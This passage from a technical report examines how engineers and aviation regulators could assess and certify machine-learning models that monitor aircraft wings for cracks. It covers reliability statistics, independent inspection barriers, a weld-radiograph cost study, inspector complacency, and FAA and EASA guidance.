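
Testing removes that doubt quickly, because a terrible system would soon fail. For the same limit of 1 in 2,000 (0.0005), the worst-case failure probabilities are:

| Uses without failure | Expert 90% sure of the limit | Expert 99% sure of the limit |
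|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The figure never drops below 0.0005, however long the testing continues, because the expert claimed nothing better. It could drop further if the expert also gave some probability to the system having no faults. That might be reasonable for a very simple program with a formal proof of correctness, but not for a learned crack model, which everyone expects to miss some cracks.

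Worst-case assumptions greatly increase the number of failure-free uses required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many uses without failure would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. If every failure probability is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 are needed. With worst-case priors, the number is between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the limits the expert gives. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to 9,229 with equally likely probabilities and to between 52,000 and 63,000 with worst-case priors.

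These figures assume independent uses. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic, because a bad system may be very likely to get through a long test without failing. For example, a crack model that fails only in the cold could get through a mild summer without failing. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they also find situations where a run without failures should give an assessor less confidence than a run with a few failures.

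### Asking less of the model

A crack model doesn't have to meet the limit for the whole aircraft. For the wing hole, the chance of a structural failure before the next scheduled visit is

P(crack) × P(model misses it, given a crack) × P(part fails, given a missed crack)

Suppose one hole in 1,000 has a crack, the model misses 5% of cracks, and a missed crack has a 1 in 500 chance of causing failure, the figure used earlier. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10 million chance that a given hole has a crack that the model misses and that causes failure. Engineers can test the 5% miss rate, because finding 59 out of 59 cracks is enough to show with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than 5%.

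With this calculation, the claim depends mostly on the other two factors. The last one is easy to get wrong because the cracks the model misses may not be typical. If it mainly misses long cracks, which were rare in its training data, the chance of failure might be 1 in 50, and the total would be ten times higher.

Britain's nuclear regulators accepted a modest claim of this kind for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor. The system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but Bishop and colleagues report that industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. Statistical testing later supported the weaker figure. Littlewood and Strigini report that under guidelines for the British nuclear industry,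 nobody could assume better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, whatever the evidence.

Another way to avoid testing for rare failures is to check every possible input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) does this for a simplified system that warns pilots of collisions. A very large table gives the correct advice for every situation on a grid. A neural network reproduces at least 97% of the table, and a small table stores the cases the network gets wrong, so together they give the correct advice everywhere on the grid. Crack monitoring has no such table, because engineers can't list every signal a wing might produce or the crack behind each one.

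### Keeping an independent barrier

At Sizewell B, the second protection system made the modest claim acceptable. On an aircraft, the equivalent is a periodic inspection that takes place regardless of the model's output. If the model misses 5% of cracks and the inspectors miss 10%, the share missed by both is 0.5% only if the misses are independent.

Suppose a tenth of cracks lie under thick sealant. The model misses 41% of these and the inspectors miss 55%. Of the other cracks, the model misses 1% and the inspectors 5%. The overall miss rates are still 5% and 10%, but the share that both miss is

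0.1 × 0.41 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 2.3%

That is more than four times the figure from simple multiplication. The cause is the same one Littlewood and Strigini give for separately written programs failing together. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard.

Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence that using several versions brings some benefit over using one.

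Testing can hardly ever establish that failures are independent at the very low rates that matter for safety, though it can disprove it. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. If the failures were independent, the joint rate would be about 1,000 times lower. A test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of showing a joint failure, so the engineers would probably see none and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

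Without an argument for independence, engineers can safely claim only that the share of wing cracks missed by both the model and the inspectors is no higher than the lower of their two miss rates, 5%. They can support a lower figure by testing both on the same cracks. If neither test set nor inspection produced a joint miss in 300 cracks, they could claim a joint miss rate of at most 1%. They can also choose an inspection that relies on different physics, such as an ultrasonic probe from the other side of the joint when the model uses strain readings from the skin. A second model trained on the same signals would be a poor safeguard because it could share the first one's errors, as Pyle's 60 networks did.

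### Running in shadow mode

Before relying on a model, an airline can run it in shadow mode. The model processes every flight's readings and engineers record its output, but the output doesn't affect maintenance. If the inspectors don't see the output, their findings are a fair test of it.

Shadow operation quickly shows how often the model raises false calls, how many sensors fail and how many readings are unfamiliar. It takes much longer to show how often the model misses cracks. With an inspection every 6,000 flights and five flights a day, inspectors open each wing about once every 3.3 years. If one hole in 1,000 has a crack, 200 wings would yield 60 cracks in roughly 1,000 years. A shared programme covering 10,000 wings would need about 20 years. Shadow operation can therefore only supplement laboratory tests on real cracks.

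The records need to show whether each error was a false alarm or a missed crack. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that show only that a classifier was wrong, not which kind of error it made. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the wing, four false alarms cost €20,000 in unnecessary openings, while four missed cracks carry an expected loss of €2 million.

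Salako and Muhammad also explain why it gets harder to check a system once people act on its output. If a driverless car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if mechanics drill out a hole because of an alarm, they destroy the evidence unless they measure the crack first. They suggest logging the software version and operating conditions with each decision, so that assessors don't mix results from different systems.

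Evidence from one setting carries over only partly to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example from driverless cars. In it, 200 scenarios driven without failure in a new setting give 84% confidence that the car meets its target. Another 1,000 from the old setting raise this only to about 90%, and the gain levels off as more are added. Similarly, a shadow trial on long, cold routes would probably add only limited confidence for an airline flying short, hot ones.

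### The weld study

Engineers also have to decide when they have tested a model enough. British safety law uses the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that people should reduce it until the money and effort needed to reduce it further would far outweigh the benefit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a neural network that detects defects in X-ray images of industrial welds rather than aircraft parts.

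The network was tested on 246 radiographs. For each true condition, its answers were counted and Bayes' rule was used to estimate how often it would give each answer in future. The prior was a uniform Dirichlet, which treats every possible set of error rates as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary radiograph to each of the four possible answers before counting the real ones.

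Of 64 cracked welds, the network called two sound and recognised the other 62. The estimated miss rate is

(2 + 1) / (64 + 4) = 3/68 ≈ 4.4%

The raw rate is 3.1%. With lack of penetration, in which the weld metal doesn't reach through the whole joint, the network got all 60 right. The estimated miss rate is still not zero:

(0 + 1) / (60 + 4) = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

Di Francesco and colleagues then compared three ways of checking a weld. An inspector examines every radiograph at £350 each, or the network decides alone, or the network screens the images and an inspector checks only those in which it reports a crack or lack of penetration. The average costs per radiograph, including repairs and the expected cost of failures, were:

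| True condition | Inspector | Network alone | Network, then inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect, so the best choice depends on what proportion of welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is the best choice when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

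The hybrid is worse than the network alone at detecting cracks because the inspector sees only the welds that the network has flagged. The inspector can correct false calls but can't find cracks that the network misses. An aircraft system that sends inspectors only to flagged holes has the same gap.

The result for lack of penetration depends heavily on the prior. A missed weld costs about £97,500 on average, so a miss rate of 1/64 adds about £1,520 to the network's cost. If the prior had added a tenth of a radiograph to the count for each answer instead of a whole one, the network's cost would fall to about £3,160, less than the inspector's £3,350. Sixty correct answers are too few to show which prior is better. For the wing, where a missed crack has an expected cost of €500,000, the same miss rate would add about €7,800 per cracked hole, more than the €5,000 it costs to open the wing.

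Di Francesco and colleagues also estimate how much further testing is worth. Perfect knowledge of the network's error rates would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 radiographs that show lack of penetration, but nothing for sound welds, because no result would change the choice. They treat the risk as low enough once further testing costs more than it is worth. For a safety-critical aircraft part, that rule makes sense only after the failure probability is below the legal cap.

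### Compared with inspectors who also miss cracks

Di Francesco and colleagues assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake, which they call unrealistic but chose as the hardest benchmark for the network. With their costs, using the network alone becomes cheaper than using the inspector if the inspector misses more than about 1.2% of welds with lack of penetration, or 3.8% of cracked welds. Those are low miss rates for human inspection. The usual standard for a detection test on aircraft parts allows 10%.

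Engineers should therefore compare a monitoring system with the actual performance of inspection, which varies a lot. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) explains that the chance of finding a flaw of a given size depends on the flaw's other characteristics and the inspection conditions. It suggests using simulated images to test both inspectors and the algorithms that screen images for them. Testing both on the same cracks would give the fairest comparison. If inspectors really miss 10% of cracks and the model misses 5%, engineers would need roughly 340 cracks to have a good chance of showing the difference. Testing that many specimens is a lot of work but feasible, unlike testing 30 million.

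Even a fair comparison of miss rates is incomplete. Littlewood and Strigini observe that requiring an alarm to be no worse than the present system is ambiguous, because the alarm's effect on safety also depends on its false alarms, its display and the training of the people who respond. A model that finds more cracks than the inspectors but also flags hundreds of sound wings a year may leave an airline worse off if mechanics start to ignore its warnings. The model also has far more chances to find a crack than the inspectors do in two visits, but these help little if it misses the same crack every time.

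### One model on every aircraft

The most serious objection to replacing inspectors with a model is that it can make the same error on every aircraft. Suppose 20 wings in a fleet are cracked. If the model has an independent 5% chance of missing each crack, it will miss one on average. If instead there is a 5% chance that the model can't recognise this kind of crack at all, it will still miss one on average, but it will probably find either all 20 or none. An expected-cost calculation treats the two cases alike, but a regulator should treat the second as worse, because when errors are independent, most of the other cracks are already under repair when the discovery of the first missed crack alerts everyone.

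Strigini (2025) gave a version of this argument for whole aircraft at a workshop. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on no more than 1 flight in 10 million, but 10% turn out much worse, at 1 in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of up to about

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 1,000

The 10% is only an illustration, but almost any serious doubt about a whole type outweighs the small failure probability that engineers calculated for sound types. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which authorities grounded after two crashes, as an example of how wrong an assessment before service can be.

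Human inspection can also fail in the same way across a fleet, because inspectors follow the same manual. No manual told UPS mechanics to inspect the bearing in the MD-11 engine mount, and inspections across the Cessna fleet relied on the wrong critical crack length. Once someone finds a fault in a model, it is easier to correct everywhere, and engineers can rerun the corrected model on stored signals to see which other aircraft the faulty version wrongly cleared. But an inspector following a poor procedure may still notice something odd that doesn't show up in the signals a model receives.

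Airlines can limit the risk by introducing monitoring in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifying a new aircraft requires confidence only in the first six months or so of flying by a small fleet, because safe operation then supports confidence in the next, larger stage. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, develop this into a method for expanding the use of a new system while keeping the risk acceptable. The 2014 argument relies on a good chance that the software has no faults, which can't be assumed for a learned model. Airlines can make up for this by continuing to inspect at the old interval during each stage, as long as they count missed cracks rather than wait for accidents.

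Updates create the same problem again, because a new version can reach every aircraft overnight. Installing it on 20 wings first would reveal software faults and a jump in false calls, but little about missed cracks. If one hole in 1,000 is cracked, there is a 98% chance that none of the 20 holes is. The detection test that engineers repeat for each new version should therefore also use stored signals from every crack that inspectors have confirmed in the fleet, including those the old version missed.

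## What do aviation authorities require?

An airline that has tested a crack model still needs permission to use it to postpone an inspection. In the United States, the FAA's certification staff must approve the design of the monitoring system, and then its Flight Standards staff, who oversee airlines, must authorise the particular airline to use it. The FAA's advisory circular AC 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), covers the second approval.

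The FAA calls a system "certified for credit" if its design approval lets it add to, replace or change accepted maintenance work. An airline doesn't need authorisation to use sensor readings for its own extra tasks that don't affect airworthiness.

### The route to maintenance credit

The manufacturer and the airline first have to state how they will use the readings. For the wing hole, they could declare that inspectors will open the wing every 12,000 flights instead of every 6,000, unless the model gives more than a 5% chance of a crack longer than 1.5 mm. "The system monitors the wing for cracks" is too vague to approve. The FAA also expects the manufacturer to specify how often the system samples data, how much data can be missing and how the ground computers should analyse it.

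They then classify the consequences of a wrong output. The FAA starts with the monitored part, which it calls the root system, and considers how serious its failure would be. The classification defaults to "critical" if the monitoring fulfils a task in the Airworthiness Limitations or in an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Damage-tolerance inspections belong to the Airworthiness Limitations, so the wing hole would be critical no matter how well the model did in tests. The classification affects all later steps, including data security and the minimum standards for analysis.

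Validation has to cover the whole chain, from the sensor to the person who acts on the result. On the 2009 Super Puma, the data card was the weak point. The FAA wants ground equipment to be as accurate and trustworthy as the rest of the chain, although much of it is ordinary commercial hardware. The airline also needs a procedure for missing data, which may be to return to the conventional inspection.

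The FAA first worked out this approach for helicopters, in a chapter of AC 29-2C, its guidance on certifying large helicopters. Labay (2018), in *Integrated Aircraft Health Monitoring*, an FAA presentation, describes the chapter as an end-to-end concept for systems that monitor a helicopter's health and use. It covers the installation of the equipment, the evidence for the credit and the instructions for keeping the system working. Rajamani (2025), in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, adds that it suggests ways to guard against faults in commercial computers, such as using two different kinds of hardware or sending the data by parallel paths. (IVHM, or integrated vehicle health management, is the industry's broad term for such monitoring.)

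The last step is to change the approved maintenance instructions, and the procedure depends on where the inspection comes from:

- Routine tasks mostly come from MSG-3, the industry's method for planning scheduled maintenance. Rajamani explains that engineers first judge how severe each failure would be, then choose tasks to prevent it. A recently added third stage lets them decide whether monitoring can replace a conventional task or be combined with a less frequent one.
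- If the inspection is in the Airworthiness Limitations, the manufacturer needs the FAA to approve a revised limitation.
- If a directive requires the inspection, the airline or manufacturer can propose an alternative method of compliance. The FAA can approve it if it provides an acceptable level of safety.

Rajamani illustrates a combined task with an engine whose bearings shed metal particles as they wear. Mechanics check magnetic plugs in the oil system every 100 flight hours. If the manufacturer adds a sensor that counts particles continuously, the plug check might move to every 500 hours, which would eliminate four out of five checks. Halving the inspections at the wing hole would also reduce manual work, but missing a crack there is much more serious.

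The airline then applies for an operations specification numbered D302, at least 90 days before it intends to use the system for credit. It has to identify the aircraft, the people responsible, the training and how alerts reach mechanics. Anyone who decides from the data alone that an aircraft is airworthy needs a mechanic's or repairman's certificate, so a model cannot formally make that decision. The FAA also wants a record of both faults that the system missed and alarms that a workshop could not confirm, and operators without a formal surveillance programme should report them. Salako and Muhammad found that many operational logs do not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

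The circular also bars airlines from using monitoring in place of a "Required Inspection Item". This is a separate inspector's check of maintenance work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, not a scheduled search for cracks. If mechanics repair the wing hole, an inspector still has to check the repair, whatever the sensor indicates afterwards.

### The industry standards

Two SAE International standards provide some of the engineering detail. The 2021 guidelines for fixed-wing aircraft (ARP6461A) cover developing and certifying structural monitoring. *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025) applies to the whole aircraft and the equipment on the ground. Its principle is that a health management system's integrity should match the worst effect the system's failure could have on the aircraft.

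ARP7122 reduces the design work to nine questions. According to Rajamani, one covers the justification for monitoring, six cover the design and its protection against failures, and two cover documentation and continued validation. MSG-3 currently accepts monitoring only as a substitute for a conventional task or in combination with one. ARP7122 is also meant to let a manufacturer design monitoring into a new aircraft that never had a conventional task. Such an aircraft has no old inspection to compare the model with, so the model's miss rate has to be justified directly against the safety limit.

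### What machine learning adds

The FAA's circular on health management has no special provisions for machine learning, but EASA has a concept paper on it. The second issue, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2). EASA addressed Level 3, advanced automation, later. Systems at higher levels make more of the decisions.

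One set of objectives concerns the data. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an applicant selected and labelled the data and whether they represent the conditions of use. For the wing hole, an applicant with data from 60 laboratory plates, all with fresh glue, would struggle to show that they do.

The applicant also has to declare an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and show that the evidence covers it without gaps. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking each one, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), which calls this a significant engineering hurdle when there are many dimensions. (ODD stands for operational design domain.)

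An invented example shows why. Suppose engineers divide temperature, load, crack length, sealant thickness and sensor age into five ranges each, which gives 3,125 boxes. They can read one specimen at every temperature and load as its crack grows, so each specimen covers 125 boxes, and 25 specimens cover every box once. If the applicant had to show 90% detection with 95% confidence in every box, it would need 29 specimens for each combination of sealant thickness and sensor age, or 725 in total. The usual military guide recommends at least 60 flaws for an entire hit-or-miss test, and at least 40 if the instrument also gives the size of the signal. To test fewer than 725 specimens, the applicant would have to argue that some boxes behave alike, and that argument is weakest for the cold boxes with old glue.

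As Christensen and colleagues summarise the objectives, EASA also wants quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than in its tests. One general-purpose bound, for a fixed model and n independent test cases, holds with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 300 test cracks and no misses, the general bound gives an upper limit of 7% on the miss rate. The simpler calculation for tests without failures gives 1% from the same result. The general bound is valid but much too loose to be useful here, and it would take about 15,000 test cracks without a miss to bring it down to 1%. Both limits assume that new cracks come from the same population as the test cracks, so they apply only within the operating domain that the test cracks represent.

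EASA's concept paper lists the uncertainties of machine learning among the main challenges it addresses. In one of its examples, from air traffic control, a learned model predicts how long an aircraft will take to fly its final approach, and a second model, trained on the first one's output, sets a buffer to add to the spacing between aircraft. Before either model runs, a selector checks whether they cover the situation, and if they don't, the system uses a conservative calculation instead. This approach to uncertainty would also suit cracks in the wing, with a margin added to the estimated crack length and a return to the fixed inspection schedule when a reading is outside what the model covers.

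EASA wants applicants to detect falling performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after approval. For a crack model, that again calls for some inspections that do not depend on the model.

### Drafts and decisions

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3 systems, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

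In separate formal rulemaking, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) lists its contents as detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Boeing, Thales and the FAA were in the group that helped write it, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

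EASA's second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that, as of 10 September, it had not appeared and EASA still had to respond to the comments on the first proposal. An airline planning to monitor wings therefore doesn't yet know what rules will apply specifically to maintenance.

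The European standards body EUROCAE and SAE are jointly drafting an industry standard for developing learned systems in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. On 2 October 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

The FAA has published less on machine learning. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates learned systems, whose behaviour engineers fix before use, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. A crack model with frozen weights is a learned system, and is easier to assure than one that retrains itself on each flight's readings. The FAA favours introducing AI in small steps and relying on industry standards where possible.

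Most of these texts are guidance or drafts:

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| Airworthiness Limitations and airworthiness directives | Binding |
| Operations specification D302 | Binding on an airline that holds it |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding, in phases; it reaches aviation through changes to the EU's basic aviation law |
| AC 43-218 and AC 29-2C | Guidance; an applicant can propose another method |
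| ARP6461A and ARP7122 | Voluntary industry standards |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance that EASA calls neither definitive nor detailed |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft when last listed, in October 2026 |

Guidance can still matter a great deal, because EASA may refer to its concept paper in the formal documents of a certification project, and an applicant who ignored it would then have to justify a different approach. Even when EASA adopts specifications like those in NPA 2025-07, they are normally soft law, which lets an applicant show compliance in another way.

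### Corrosion inspections timed by predicted risk

EASA gives two maintenance examples in Issue 02. In the first, a model helps decide when to inspect for corrosion. Airlines now inspect a fleet at fixed intervals, which they adjust according to how much corrosion they find. A model could instead use each aircraft's own history, including its cargo (such as seafood) and its exposure to rain, de-icing fluid and pollution, along with inspection findings from other aircraft. It would output a risk level for each area of each aircraft.

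A planning engineer would use the output to schedule an inspection while the aircraft is still safe and a repair is still economic. EASA classifies this as Level 1A, the lowest Level 1 category, on the grounds that the system only provides information. But EASA is less certain in its discussion, where it first suggests 1B because the system supports a decision, then notes that the final choice also depends on hangar space and access. Whether the system sends a weekly report or a warning could determine the level. EASA also considers that a later version could schedule inspections with no human involvement in the planning, which would be Level 3A.

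The level describes how people and the system share the work, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous a wrong prediction would be. As EASA points out, people can always inspect an aircraft even if the system has not scheduled an inspection, but an engineer who sees "low risk" beside an area has little reason to send anyone there. If the system moves an inspection from year six to year eight and the corrosion is worse than predicted, the delay is equally dangerous at Level 1A and Level 3A.

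### Damage detection in images

In the second example, an inspector heats a composite panel and photographs it with an infrared camera. Water or a loose layer inside changes how the panel holds and conducts heat, so it shows up in the image. A learned model marks suspicious areas and gives the type and severity of the damage. The inspector decides whether the structure is sound, has damage within the allowed limits, or needs closer inspection or repair, and signs for the decision. EASA classifies this as Level 1B.

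The model may be used only on the kinds of structure, material and damage it was trained for, much as human inspectors qualify for particular methods. EASA also compares the model with ordinary test equipment, which technicians adjust using a test piece with a known defect. The maintenance organisation would train the model on a data set from the aircraft manufacturer, then show that it classifies every standard sample correctly. EASA calls this calibrating the model, but it does not check whether the model's probabilities match observed frequencies.

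Getting every sample right is weak evidence if there are few samples. A model that finds only 80% of defects would still pass a test with ten defective samples about 11% of the time. EASA also requires a learned tool to detect damage as well as the manufacturer's equipment does. It interprets existing European rules as allowing such tools, because those rules let a maintenance organisation use different equipment if it has verified that the two are equivalent. Showing equivalence requires a proper detection test, and the organisation has to satisfy the authority that approves it.

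EASA warns that inspectors may become complacent. An inspector who trusts the system may look less carefully at images it marks as clear, and many of these inspections exist to find damage before it reaches its critical size.

In the earlier example, an inspector working alone misses 10% of defects and the tool misses 5%. If the inspector accepts everything the tool finds, checks the remaining images with full care, and misses defects independently of the tool, only 0.5% of defects get past both. An inspector who mostly trusts the images the tool marks as clear, and catches only 30% of the defects it missed, would let 3.5% through, which is still better than working alone. But on an unfamiliar structure where the tool misses 40% of defects, the same inspector would let 28% through, nearly three times as many as without the tool. Over-reliance does the most harm where the tool performs worst,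 and inspectors will have learnt to trust it from images where it performs well.

EASA responds in Issue 02 that the human makes the final decision and that maintenance organisations already have safety management systems for human error. By 2026 it was warning that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An organisation could have inspectors record their own finding before they see the tool's, or test them with images of known defects that the tool has been set to mark as clear. Both measures would reduce the time the tool saves.

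### When a tool needs qualification

According to EASA's 2026 conference paper, an AI tool that an approved organisation uses in its work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. These details may change, because Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as separate work in the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027.

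For the wing hole, the result of the test depends on how the model is used. In shadow mode nobody acts on the model, so there is nothing to qualify. If inspectors still open the wing every 6,000 flights and use the model only to look sooner, every hole gets an independent check at the old interval, and there is a good case that the model needs no qualification. If inspectors open only the wings that the model flags, nobody verifies its clear results. A wrong one could lead to a crash, so the tool should need qualification at a demanding level.

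The same reasoning applies to the image tool. An inspector verifies its output by reading every picture independently. If the inspector starts merely glancing at the clear ones, verification becomes a formality, and the organisation may not notice the change.

### A number for calibration

No aviation rule in force limits how far a crack model's probabilities may differ from observed frequencies. The FAA's circular on health management gives no such figure, and neither do EASA's two maintenance examples. Rajamani describes ARP7122 as a roadmap with no prescriptive details, in which the applicant sets its own success criteria. Its counterpart for engines, SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, explicitly leaves open how much evidence is enough. SAE expects the applicant and the regulator to settle how critical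 the system is and how to protect against its failures. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties* lists the calibration of uncertainty among the measures of reliability, but for defence systems.

An applicant could avoid the question by not using the model's probabilities. If the applicant fixes the alarm threshold and the model version, the system becomes a detector like the vacuum sensors, and the evidence is a detection curve with a false-call rate. This is probably the easiest case to make to a regulator today, but the airline can't adjust the date of the next inspection based on the model's uncertainty.

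If the probabilities do affect decisions, the applicant can derive a requirement from the cap on failure. Take the earlier cap of 1 in 100,000 for the period up to the next hangar visit, and a 1 in 500 chance that a crack causes failure in that time. Leaving aside the small risk from sound holes, the share of cracked holes among those that stay closed can be at most

0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.5%

The 5% threshold in the declaration at the start of the route would fail this test. A hole with a 5% chance of a crack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, which is ten times the cap. The applicant might instead leave a hole closed only when the model puts the chance of a crack below 0.25%, and claim that no more than 0.5% of the holes left closed are actually cracked. The claim would then hold even if the model understated the chance of a crack by a factor of two.

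To support the claim, inspectors would open holes from this group at random. If they detect 90% of cracks, they would have to open 665 holes and find no cracks to show with 95% confidence that the share of cracked holes is below 0.5%. At €5,000 per hole, that costs about €3.3 million. An airline with 200 wings couldn't do it alone, so the manufacturer would have to pool results from many fleets. Even if the true share were 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, the model would have a 45% chance of failing the test because inspectors found at least one crack.

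A regulator could still object that the result is an average over the group, while the cap is meant to protect each aircraft. A few wings with loose sensors could be far above 0.5%. The 1 in 500 figure also has to hold for the cracks that the model misses. The applicant would need separate evidence for both points.

### Regulators and applicants

Rajamani, a consultant who helped write the SAE standards, says certification has kept monitoring from being used more widely. Airlines have mostly installed systems that save money without affecting safety, because those need little approval. He argues that the new guidance makes it harder to claim that regulators oppose monitoring, but he expects more prescriptive standards to take a while.

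*Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*, a slide presentation that draws on an airline industry paper, is more pessimistic, claiming that regulators, operators and manufacturers still don't recognise certified credit and leave little room to plan maintenance from predictions. This is too broad, since the FAA has approved vacuum sensors as an alternative to some required inspections on the 737. It is more accurate for predictions, because those sensors only detect whether a crack is present.

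EASA holds that AI must not lower the level of safety people expect, and that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It encourages applicants to talk to regulators early, before they discuss a formal route to approval. Proportionality can hurt applicants, because a company may spend years growing cracks in specimens before it learns whether the regulator considers the evidence sufficient.

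A fixed limit on the calibration error would be a bad rule, although it would give applicants certainty. The model for 1,000 wing holes described earlier had an average error of 3.55 percentage points, so it would pass a limit of 4 points. Yet in the holes that the airline would have left alone, cracks were twice as common as the model predicted. Regulators could instead standardise the method and require every applicant to state which parts would go uninspected and what share of them could be damaged.
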